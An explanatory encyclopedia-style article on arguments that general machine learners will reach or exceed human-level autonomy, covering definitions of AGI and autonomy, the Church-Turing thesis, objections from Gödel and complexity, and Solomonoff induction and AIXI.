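# Arguments that general machine learners will match or surpass human autonomy

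## What is predicted, and who predicts it

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program acquires an ability from examples or practice instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many such programs do only one thing, such as recognising faces or filtering spam. Since the 1950s, however, some researchers have expected machines that can learn nearly anything a person can, and that will go on to act at least as independently as people do. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book already combines "autonomous self-control" with the ability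 to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was created.

Those who make the prediction disagree about why it should come true. Some rely on mathematics, some on the brain or on evolution, and others on the growth of computing power and the record of machine learning. They also differ in how much they claim. One writer may hold only that such a machine is physically possible, while another expects it within a decade. An objection that refutes the second claim may not affect the first.

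### How machines learn

Most of today's widely capable systems are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by the strength, or "weight", of its connection, adds up the results and passes a number on. In a network that processes images, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the first layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these features in training, without a programmer writing them in. It produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Developers of large systems repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

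Reinforcement learning trains a program with numerical rewards instead of correct answers. The program tries something and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human raters, or from an automatic check that a mathematical answer is right or that a piece of code works.

Both kinds of training require arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. A network that uses each of its billion weights once, for one multiplication and one addition, performs about two billion FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

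Several of the arguments also use Bayesian updating, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. For each hypothesis, the rule multiplies its initial probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 99% chance of being fair and a 1% chance of having two heads, and then ten tosses all come up heads. A fair coin would do that once in 1,024 trials on average, while a two-headed coin always would, so the rule raises the probability that the coin has two heads from 1% to about 91%. A learner that follows this rule needs initial probabilities, and much of the later mathematics starts with how to choose them.

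### General learners

A general learner is a system that can learn to do a very wide range of tasks well, including ones its makers did not foresee. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned to play the board game Go far better than people do, and it beat the best human players, but it is not a general learner because it could not learn an unrelated skill such as contract law.

Generality comes in degrees, so anyone making an argument about general learners has to specify how wide a range of tasks they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) names AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, alongside AlphaGo as a system that is superhuman in a single domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, among general-purpose systems because users can adapt such models to related tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

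Being able to do many things is also different from being able to learn many things. A trained language model may answer questions on thousands of subjects with weights that no longer change. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that an ideal learner should be compared with the network's design and training method together, because those do the learning, rather than with the finished model. Skill at a thousand tasks is evidence that the training method is general, but it does not show whether the finished model can learn a new task while in use.

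### Autonomy

Engineers and philosophers mean different things by "autonomy". In robotics and AI, it usually means working without human guidance. An AI agent is a system that takes actions in some environment, for instance by operating a computer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to run without its user's involvement, and distinguishes this from how capable the agent is.

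Their example is a research assistant that can browse the web, run code and write documents. A user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At the lowest of five levels of autonomy, the user plans the work, searches for reports and opens the datasets, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code. At the middle level, the agent plans and carries out the work but asks the user which literature to pursue and whether the references look reliable. At the highest level, the agent reads, revises its own plan, downloads and analyses government data, and rewrites the report several times, while the user can only watch a log and press an emergency off-switch. The model, the tools and the request are the same at every level, so an agent can be highly capable but barely autonomous.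 A program with little capability can also be highly autonomous, for example if it can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised all day.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision that developers make. The predictions about general learners concern a system's ability to pursue goals over long periods without human help, choosing subgoals, correcting its errors and learning along the way. A developer can give an agent complete freedom even if it lacks this ability. Feng and colleagues also propose a test that comes closer to measuring the ability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it misses the pass mark, a user may approve or reject its steps in the next round, then give advice in the round after that, with the help increasing until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level.

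Autonomy is harder to sustain over long tasks because small error rates compound, an effect that short tests don't show. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake completes a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. The definition of autonomy should therefore include error correction. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) treat autonomy as one dimension of an agent, separate from goal-directed behaviour, learning and consistency over time. They criticize a well-known collection of agent benchmarks for measuring particular skills, such as competitive programming, rather than these dimensions.

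Philosophers generally mean something stronger by autonomy than engineers do. Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, follows Kant in taking it to be the capacity to decide one's own goal or principle of action. A self-driving car that picks its own route is autonomous in the engineer's sense but not in Kant's, because someone else decided that its purpose is to drive. Totschnig argues that a machine could in principle be autonomous in Kant's sense too. He opposes a view common among writers on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a rational agent would never change its final goal because doing so would defeat that goal. Totschnig replies that this view rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a machine that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well revise its aims.

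A response from computer science, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, attributes part of the dispute to a difference between what engineers often call a goal, which is a fixed, measurable quantity, and goals in the ordinary, more abstract sense. The dispute has limited bearing on the predictions because most of them concern autonomy in the engineer's sense. A critic who thinks autonomy requires self-chosen ultimate goals can accept that a machine will run a company unaided for years and still deny that it is autonomous.

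### What counts as human level

Unless stated otherwise, "human level" means performance about equal to a typical person's across most mental tasks. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "AGI" in nearly the same sense, for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already exceed people at many tasks, since current models do so at some tasks but lack breadth.

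Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure this. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning, social cognition and executive functions, which include planning and self-control. They would test AI systems on unpublished tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample a system outperforms on each faculty. The closest they come to defining human-level performance is a score above the sample's median on all ten.

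Most people would miss that mark. If the ten faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the share would be only one in eleven. A machine could therefore match a typical person overall and still fail because of a single weak faculty. Burnell and colleagues deliberately accept this strictness because they expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

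*A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' intelligence tests to ten domains and combines the results into one percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, the company's newest flagship at the time, scored 57%. Both models did well on tasks that required knowledge but very poorly at storing new long-term memories. That weakness matters more than the total score for predictions about learners, because a system that cannot retain what it learns will struggle to improve during a long task.

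Another family of definitions, associated with the AI researcher François Chollet, is based on how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, rather than on its level of performance. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of definitions to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological tests or skill acquisition. Under definitions based on economic effects, the claim could not be judged without data on the replacement of workers. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions and scored them, so the exact verdicts are weak evidence. The comparison still explains how two people can agree on everything a system does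 and disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Four strengths of conclusion

A possibility claim is that a human-level general learner can exist in principle, and a feasibility claim is that people can build one. A timing claim adds a date, or a probability that one will be built by some date. A surpassing claim is that such machines will go beyond the human level.

Totschnig explicitly defends only the general possibility of a fully autonomous machine and makes no claim about whether anyone can make one today. Some agents that can be defined mathematically can never be built. For example, no computer can run the agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, an average over all computable tasks, so people can at best build approximations of it.

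Even if such machines are feasible, it remains open when they will arrive. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His deadline passed without such machines, which showed that his date was wrong but not that they are impossible. Estimates also depend on exactly what is being predicted, even when the events sound almost the same. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median estimate of 2047 for machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

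A machine that reaches the human level will not necessarily surpass it. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely, but their argument needs extra premises, such as that operators can copy a digital system exactly and run it faster on better hardware. A prediction that machines will go beyond the human level also needs a definition of "beyond". Genewein and colleagues call a system superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

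Anyone who shows that a human-level learner will exist by 2040 also shows that people can build one, and therefore that one is possible. Someone can likewise claim that a learner surpassing humans could exist, that people could build one, or that one will exist by a given year.

### The schools

The table sets out the main lines of argument, with the strongest conclusion that each can reach from its central reason.

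| School | Proponents | Central reason | Strength of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal induction | Ray Solomonoff, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, theorists of machine intelligence | Mathematics defines an ideal learner for every computable task, and real systems can approximate it | Possibility and surpassing, in principle |
| Brain emulation | Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher; Robin Hanson, an economist | A sufficiently detailed computer model of a particular brain would behave as that brain does | Feasibility; surpassing if the model runs faster than the brain |
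| Brain-like learning | Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain theorist; Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher | The brain learns by methods that people can discover and build without copying anyone's brain | Feasibility |
| Evolution | Hans Moravec, a roboticist; David Chalmers, a philosopher; Jeff Clune, a computer scientist | A process without foresight produced human intelligence, so deliberate design or artificial search can do so too | Possibility; feasibility if the search is affordable |
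| Computing trends | Moravec; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor; Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster | Computing power is approaching or passing what a brain, or the making of one, seems to require | Timing |
| Scaling | Jared Kaplan, a physicist; Gwern Branwen, an independent writer; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in his earlier view | Networks improve predictably with more size, data and computation | Feasibility; timing if the growth continues |
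| Learning from experience | Richard Sutton and David Silver, reinforcement-learning researchers | A system that learns from the results of its own actions need not stop at what people already know | Feasibility and surpassing |

Each row is a separate argument, and one person may hold several. Moravec appears twice because he argued both from evolution and from the growth of computing power. Hutter and Legg, who represent the mathematical approach, also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, which considers four routes beyond the human level: larger models, new kinds of algorithm, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI research. According to Genewein and colleagues, Solomonoff was also the first to discuss, in 1985, how AI that improves itself could produce growth whose rate keeps rising. Kurzweil later wrote two books on this idea.

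## The argument that a brain is a process a computer can carry out

Most of the schools assume that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. The usual defence of that assumption comes from physics and requires no knowledge of how brains work:

1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough memory and time can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
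3. Therefore a universal computer can do whatever a human brain does.

A universal computer can run any program, and an ordinary computer is universal if it has enough memory. Simulating a system means calculating how it changes from moment to moment. If a simulated brain received the signals that a real brain gets from the eyes and ears, it would send out the kind of commands that a real brain sends to the muscles. Brains learn, so a close enough simulation would learn too, which makes this an argument about general learners. The argument concerns only their behaviour, so someone can accept it and still doubt that the simulation would be conscious.

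Few people in the debate deny that the brain is a finite physical system. Even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is impossible, are strict materialists. The dispute is mostly about whether computers can simulate every finite physical system, and whether anyone could ever supply the right program.

### The Church-Turing thesis

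Many writers support the claim about simulation by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936. The thesis is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covers only "effective" methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an effective method as a finite number of exact instructions that produce a result in a finite number of steps, and that a person could follow with pencil and paper, using no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example.

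Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. He argued that such machines can carry out every effective method, and proved that a single universal machine can imitate any other, given a description of it on its tape. Church's definition of effective calculability looked quite different but covers exactly the same mathematical functions, which logicians generally count as strong evidence for Turing's thesis.

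In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to calculate, and the Church-Turing thesis concerns what such a person can work out by rote, not how the brain works. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosopher Jack Copeland criticises the widespread belief that Turing's results imply that a computer can simulate the brain. The results imply this only if effective methods can fully describe the brain's workings, which Copeland regards as an open question for neuroscience.

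Even careful writers confuse the two claims. John Searle, a prominent critic of AI, thought the Church-Turing thesis trivially implied that a digital computer can simulate a brain's operations. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes the shock of finding the mistake in an encyclopedia entry published under their own name. *Church-Turing thesis*, by Sevilla Molina and Rogstad, states the thesis for effective methods and then explains it as covering every function computable by physical means.

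Logic alone does not rule out a machine that can do more than a Turing machine. Copeland describes an imaginary machine that takes one minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter of a minute for its third and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps within two minutes. It could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program. Whether such a machine is physically possible is a question for physics.

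### Deutsch's principle

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed the principle that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. At each step, only a finite part of such a machine may move, and the motion must depend only on a finite part of it. The rule for the motion must also be one that can be written down in full. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original.

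An ordinary Turing machine would fail this test in a world that obeyed classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, given current knowledge of physics, it satisfies the principle. It can't compute any whole-number function that a Turing machine can't, but it performs some tasks faster.

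Deutsch gave the principle the same standing as the laws of thermodynamics. No single experiment could refute it directly, but it would be refuted if a physical theory that contradicted it survived rigorous testing. He saw no logical reason why nature should be limited to what algorithms can compute. In his view, even addition is computable only because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add.

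The principle remains a conjecture because nobody has derived it from known physical laws. Nielsen (2015) thought in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* that a proof would probably show only that computers can simulate physical systems to any desired accuracy, not perfectly. He reported progress on simplified versions of the theory of particle physics but less certainty about general relativity. Physicists still lack a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, so he could not say whether computers can simulate the evaporation of a black hole.

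These gaps matter less for brains than for the principle as a whole. The argument about brains requires only that the physics of warm tissue be computable, while Nielsen's doubtful cases involve black holes and singularities. Anyone who thinks the gaps matter for the brain has to explain how that physics could affect a nerve cell.

### Turing's case and the computational theory of mind

Turing (1950) made a case for intelligent machines that did not depend on a theory of fundamental physics. *Computing machinery and intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing allowed only digital computers as the machine player, but argued that this restriction was milder than it seemed because a digital computer can mimic any machine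 that moves between distinct states. Turing also argued that the use of electricity was not an important similarity between computers and brains, since Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century computer design used none and was in a sense equivalent to electronic computers.

Turing admitted that the nervous system does not move between distinct states, but he argued that the questioner could not take advantage of this difference from a digital computer. For example, an analogue calculator may give slightly different values for pi on different occasions, and a digital computer can imitate it by choosing at random among numbers close to 3.14. A year later he argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain. He added that this assumes calculation could in principle predict what the brain does.

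A computer might imitate a brain even if brains do not compute. Computers simulate storms, though few people think a storm is a computation. The computational theory of mind goes further and holds that thinking is itself computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a version called the computational theory of cognition, in which a cognitive system's computations causally explain its behaviour. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts suggested in 1943 that nerve cells compute, and Hilary Putnam gave the theory its modern form in the 1960s. If the theory is true, engineers could reproduce the computation and ignore most of the brain's chemistry, which would be easier than simulating its physics.

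Searle's best-known objection targets this theory. He imagined a person who speaks no Chinese holding a conversation in it by following written rules for handling the characters, without understanding any of what is said. The objection assumes that rules could produce the conversation, so it does not challenge the prediction about behaviour.

### What neural networks can represent

Another line of support comes from the mathematics of neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published versions of the universal approximation theorem. The theorem concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Such a network computes

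g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

where x is the list of inputs, A and C contain the weights, b contains a constant for each unit, and σ is the curve that describes how a unit responds. Landgrebe and Smith give the theorem in a general form. Choose any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error. As long as σ is continuous and is not a polynomial, some network of this kind stays within the margin for every input in the set.

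In a network with a single input, a pair of units can produce a bump over a short stretch of the input line, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve as closely as required. If a mind's behaviour is a function from everything it has sensed to what it does next, some network should be able to approximate it.

The theorem proves only that the network exists and sets no useful limit on its size. With ten bumps along each input, the simple construction needs ten bumps for one input but 10^100 for a hundred inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks can be much smaller when the function has structure to exploit, but the theorem does not guarantee such structure. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem also does not show that training on a limited set of examples will find the right weights. Whether any method could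 find them in a feasible time is a separate dispute within complexity theory. Landgrebe and Smith add that the theorem applies to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs, whereas people keep meeting new kinds of situation. They accept, however, that networks have enough capacity to represent what is needed.

### The objection from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent system of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, cannot prove some true statement. He showed how to construct, for any such system F, a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

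The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, used this result to argue that a computer could not match a human mind. Suppose that a program, corresponding to some system F, captures everything a mathematician can prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. So the program does not capture everything the mathematician can prove, and the same reasoning applies to any other program.

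Critics reply that the mathematician has not done better than F, because Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and F represents all of the mathematician's own reasoning. Mathematicians make mistakes and have sometimes trusted axioms that turned out to be contradictory. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested the weaker conclusion that if people are machines, they may be unable to know which machines they are. Turing had answered an early form of the objection in 1950 by pointing out that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the limits that apply to machines.

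Penrose also proposed a physical explanation. He suspects that brains use processes that no computer can simulate, governed by an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity. If he is right, the claim that computers can simulate any physical system is false, and the argument fails. Deutsch's paper allows that such physics is logically possible, but no experiment has established a process of this kind in a brain or anywhere else. Even if people have an uncomputable insight into mathematics, a machine without it might match them at most other mental tasks.

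### The objection that nobody can obtain the model

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can get the right equations for a brain's behaviour, but they do not claim that the behaviour would be uncomputable with those equations. They argue that computers can only carry out mathematical models, and that no adequate model is available for a complex system, meaning one that evolves, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. To simulate a brain from basic physics, someone would have to specify the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that continuously affect them.

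The formal part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so wealth averaged over all possible players grows by 5% a round. But one player who keeps going will win about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so that player typically loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100, a few extremely lucky players raise the average after a hundred rounds to about $13,000, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents.

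Training a machine learning model reduces its average error on past examples, and the mathematical guarantees about its future performance apply only if new examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing that distribution, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

However, a few lines of code can simulate the gamble itself, and a program that tracked the growth of individual fortunes would correctly predict the typical player's ruin. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems, so their argument must rest on the further claim that minds and their surroundings lack the regularities a learner needs. The absence of a guarantee does not establish that claim. People also learn from a limited past and act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that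 the brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But since they consider the brain wholly material, they still need to explain why no other material system could acquire this ability.

They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history and could not predict an open environment. But the original brain doesn't need to predict its environment either. The simulation would only have to act about as well as a person with the same poor foresight.

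In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) responds to the book in which Landgrebe and Smith first made their case. He argues that they show a practical impossibility under current mathematics and present it as a logical one. A logical proof would derive a contradiction from the assumption that a machine with general intelligence exists, as logicians do when they prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof. To rule out future mathematics that might succeed, they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

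Rapaport also denies that a perfect model is necessary. Human drivers have accidents, and people sometimes miss a pun or respond badly in an emergency. People get by with partial models of the world, and a complete one might overwhelm them with irrelevant detail. He argues that human abilities cover a range and that a machine only has to fall within it.

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write that their position is compatible with simulability in principle, so the remaining dispute is about feasibility. Their objection is strongest against attempts to derive a mind from the equations of physics, and weaker against methods that do not begin with a model of the brain. Evolution produced brains without any model, and training produces networks whose weights nobody specified. They regard trained networks as partial models that will fail in truly new situations. Tests could check this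 prediction, although Landgrebe and Smith distrust the benchmarks that developers usually cite.

### The objection from living things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, who study complex systems and theoretical biology, argue that people differ from machines because people are alive. An organism continually rebuilds the parts that keep it going, so some things are good or bad for it, and its goals come from that need, whereas a program gets its goals from its designers. Roli and his colleagues connect this to the discovery of affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer. Someone can use a screwdriver to turn a screw, open a tin of paint or prop up a window, and nobody could list every use, because new goals and surroundings create more. They argue that an algorithm can only work with possibilities defined in advance, and that only organisms can find truly new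 ones.

A finite procedure can generate a list that nobody can finish. A limited vocabulary and grammar, for example, produce more English sentences than anyone could list, including ones no one has used before. Similarly, a learner that can predict how a rigid metal bar will behave can judge uses it has never seen. It is harder to say whether such a learner could go beyond all the concepts it has acquired, or how often people do so. The objection also conflicts with the claim that computers can simulate every physical system. Organisms are physical systems, so if that claim is true, computers can simulate an organism discovering a new use for a screwdriver. The objection can therefore hold only if the claim is false or if the objection is limited to certain kinds of program.

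Landgrebe and Smith make a related argument in their book. They argue that machines are not alive, that a machine that could keep itself alive would be engineered life, and that nobody can engineer life because nobody can fully model it. Rapaport replies that people once used the word "machine" in a way that seemed to exclude thinking too, and that even Searle calls human bodies and brains machines. The lack of a full model settles the matter only if building something lifelike requires one.

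The part of the objection about goals mainly concerns autonomy in the philosopher's sense, which most of the predictions do not require. The part about new uses weakens the predictions more, because an agent that cannot improvise when a tool breaks will soon need human help.

### Possibility without a method or a date

Even if every reply succeeds, the argument supports only the claim that simulating a brain is possible. A clerk with pencil, paper and unlimited time could in principle carry out the same simulation by hand. The argument puts no limit on the memory or time required and does not identify the program to run.

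In 1950 Turing suggested a method and predicted a date, but neither follows from the universality of computers. He suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits would mislead an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation. The argument itself would provide a method only if someone measured a brain in enough detail to write the program, which is what proponents of brain scanning and simulation hope to do.

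## The mathematical definition of a learner for every computable task

Instead of starting from the brain, Ray Solomonoff, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg defined the best possible learner in mathematical terms and then looked for ways to approximate it. Their argument has this form:

1. One mathematically defined agent does at least as well as every other agent, on a weighted average over all computable tasks.
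2. Real programs can come closer to that agent as they get more computing power and data.
3. Therefore real programs can become general learners and eventually surpass people.

The claim about the ideal agent is a theorem, though its importance depends on the weights in the average. The claim about real programs has much weaker support.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 Solomonoff considered how to predict the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols so far. Bayesian updating solves this problem for anyone who has a list of hypotheses and an initial probability for each. Solomonoff used every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gave shorter programs higher initial probabilities. His formula requires a fixed universal computer, known as the reference machine, which reads a program as a string of bits and prints a sequence:

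M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here x is the data so far, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and M(x) is the initial probability of seeing x. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the probability of getting a particular ten-bit program would be 1/1,024. M(x) is therefore the probability that a program written this way prints x.

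Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 15. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the odds favor the shorter program by 32 to 1, which gives it a probability of about 97%. If the shorter program predicts a 1 and the longer one a 0, the combined prediction is about a 97% chance of a 1. If a 0 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out, and all later predictions come from the longer one. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite data, and the weights of those that predict the same next symbol are added together. Thirty-two 15-bit programs that agree on the next symbol therefore count for as much as one 10-bit program that disagrees with them.

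### How many errors the ideal predictor makes

This method learns quickly. If a program N bits long produces a sequence of 0s and 1s without any randomness, a predictor that always bets on the more probable symbol makes at most N mistakes. Each mistake eliminates programs that hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−N), because the true program is never eliminated, so it can halve at most N times. For a 20-bit program, the predictor would need at most 20 mistakes to find the pattern, even though about a million 20-bit strings exist.

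Solomonoff proved a similar result for sources that involve chance. As Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) state it in *Learning Universal Predictors*, the bound is

Σₜ E[ Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

where μ is the true source, a is a possible next symbol, and E is the average over the sequences that the source might produce. K(μ) is the source's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The left side adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities at every step, forever, and the right side is a finite number. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693. If the source prints only 0s and 1s, a prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.02, so the predictor could make such errors at only about 35,000 steps in an infinite sequence.

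The bound does not determine when the errors occur, and it is loose for complicated sources. If the shortest description of an environment took a trillion bits, the predictor could in principle keep making errors for longer than a human lifetime. The bound also holds only for computable sources.

### From prediction to action

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents in 2000 and called the result AIXI. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define AIXI by combining a mixture of environments with a rule for choosing actions:

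ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν, summed over all computable environments ν

next action = arg maxₐ Q*(h, a), calculated in ξ

- ν is a possible environment, meaning a program that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions.
- w(ν) is the environment's initial weight. In AIXI it comes from the universal prior, so it is roughly 2^(−K(ν)) and halves for each extra bit.
- ξ is the weighted mixture of all these environments. The agent plans as if it lived in ξ, and Bayesian updating shifts the weights as evidence arrives.
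- h is the history of actions, observations and rewards so far.
- Q*(h, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and makes the best possible choices afterwards.
- arg maxₐ picks the action with the highest value of Q*.

Later rewards usually count for less in the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37% as much as the same reward now.

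AIXI does not need a separate rule for when to explore. Suppose that the 10-bit and 15-bit programs now describe two possible environments, again with odds of 32 to 1. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The right lever gives 0 in the 10-bit environment and 1 in the 15-bit one, so a single pull of it shows which environment AIXI is in. Without discounting, trying the right lever raises the expected total reward only if more than 32 steps remain, so AIXI tries it early in a long task and ignores it near the end. As Genewein and colleagues note, such an agent explores only where it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, unlike agents that receive a bonus for anything new.

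### The Legg-Hutter measure, and what AIXI is best at

Legg and Hutter turned the same weights into a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns on average in environment μ. No agent can score higher than AIXI, because AIXI is by definition the agent that maximises this weighted average.

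That does not make AIXI the best agent in each environment. A 10-bit environment counts about a million times as much as a 30-bit one, so an agent can score higher by doing slightly better in a simple world, even if it fails completely in a more complex one. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that, for any margin smaller than a quarter of the reward scale, there is some environment where AIXI never settles within that margin of the best possible performance. The same is true of every agent that never chooses at random. But an earlier theorem by Hutter shows that if some agent can eventually perform optimally in every environment of a class, AIXI can too when its mixture covers that class.

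The range of environments is still very wide. AIXI does not need to assume, as standard theories of reinforcement learning often do, that the environment's rules stay fixed or that its current state contains everything relevant to the future. Its environments can also include other learners. If computers can simulate every physical system, as Deutsch's principle holds, then the actual world is one of these environments. The no-free-lunch theorems do not apply because they concern averages that count all problems equally, while AIXI gives simpler environments more weight.

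A person's behaviour is also a policy that the measure could score, so AIXI scores at least as high as any person. In this sense, the theory supports the claim that machine learners can surpass people. But AIXI would not necessarily beat a person at a particular human task, because people start with abilities that evolution and upbringing have fitted to this world, while AIXI starts with only a preference for short programs. Genewein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a trained model with an AIXI that has received the same training data. They accept that a more specialised method might win on a given set of benchmarks, but argue that AIXI would overtake it if the set became broad enough.

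### Programs that run on real computers

No computer can run AIXI or calculate M exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can determine which programs to include in the sum. A version that limits program length and running time is computable but still far too slow to use. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 80 million years to run every program of up to 100 bits, the equivalent of about twelve typed characters, for a thousand steps each.

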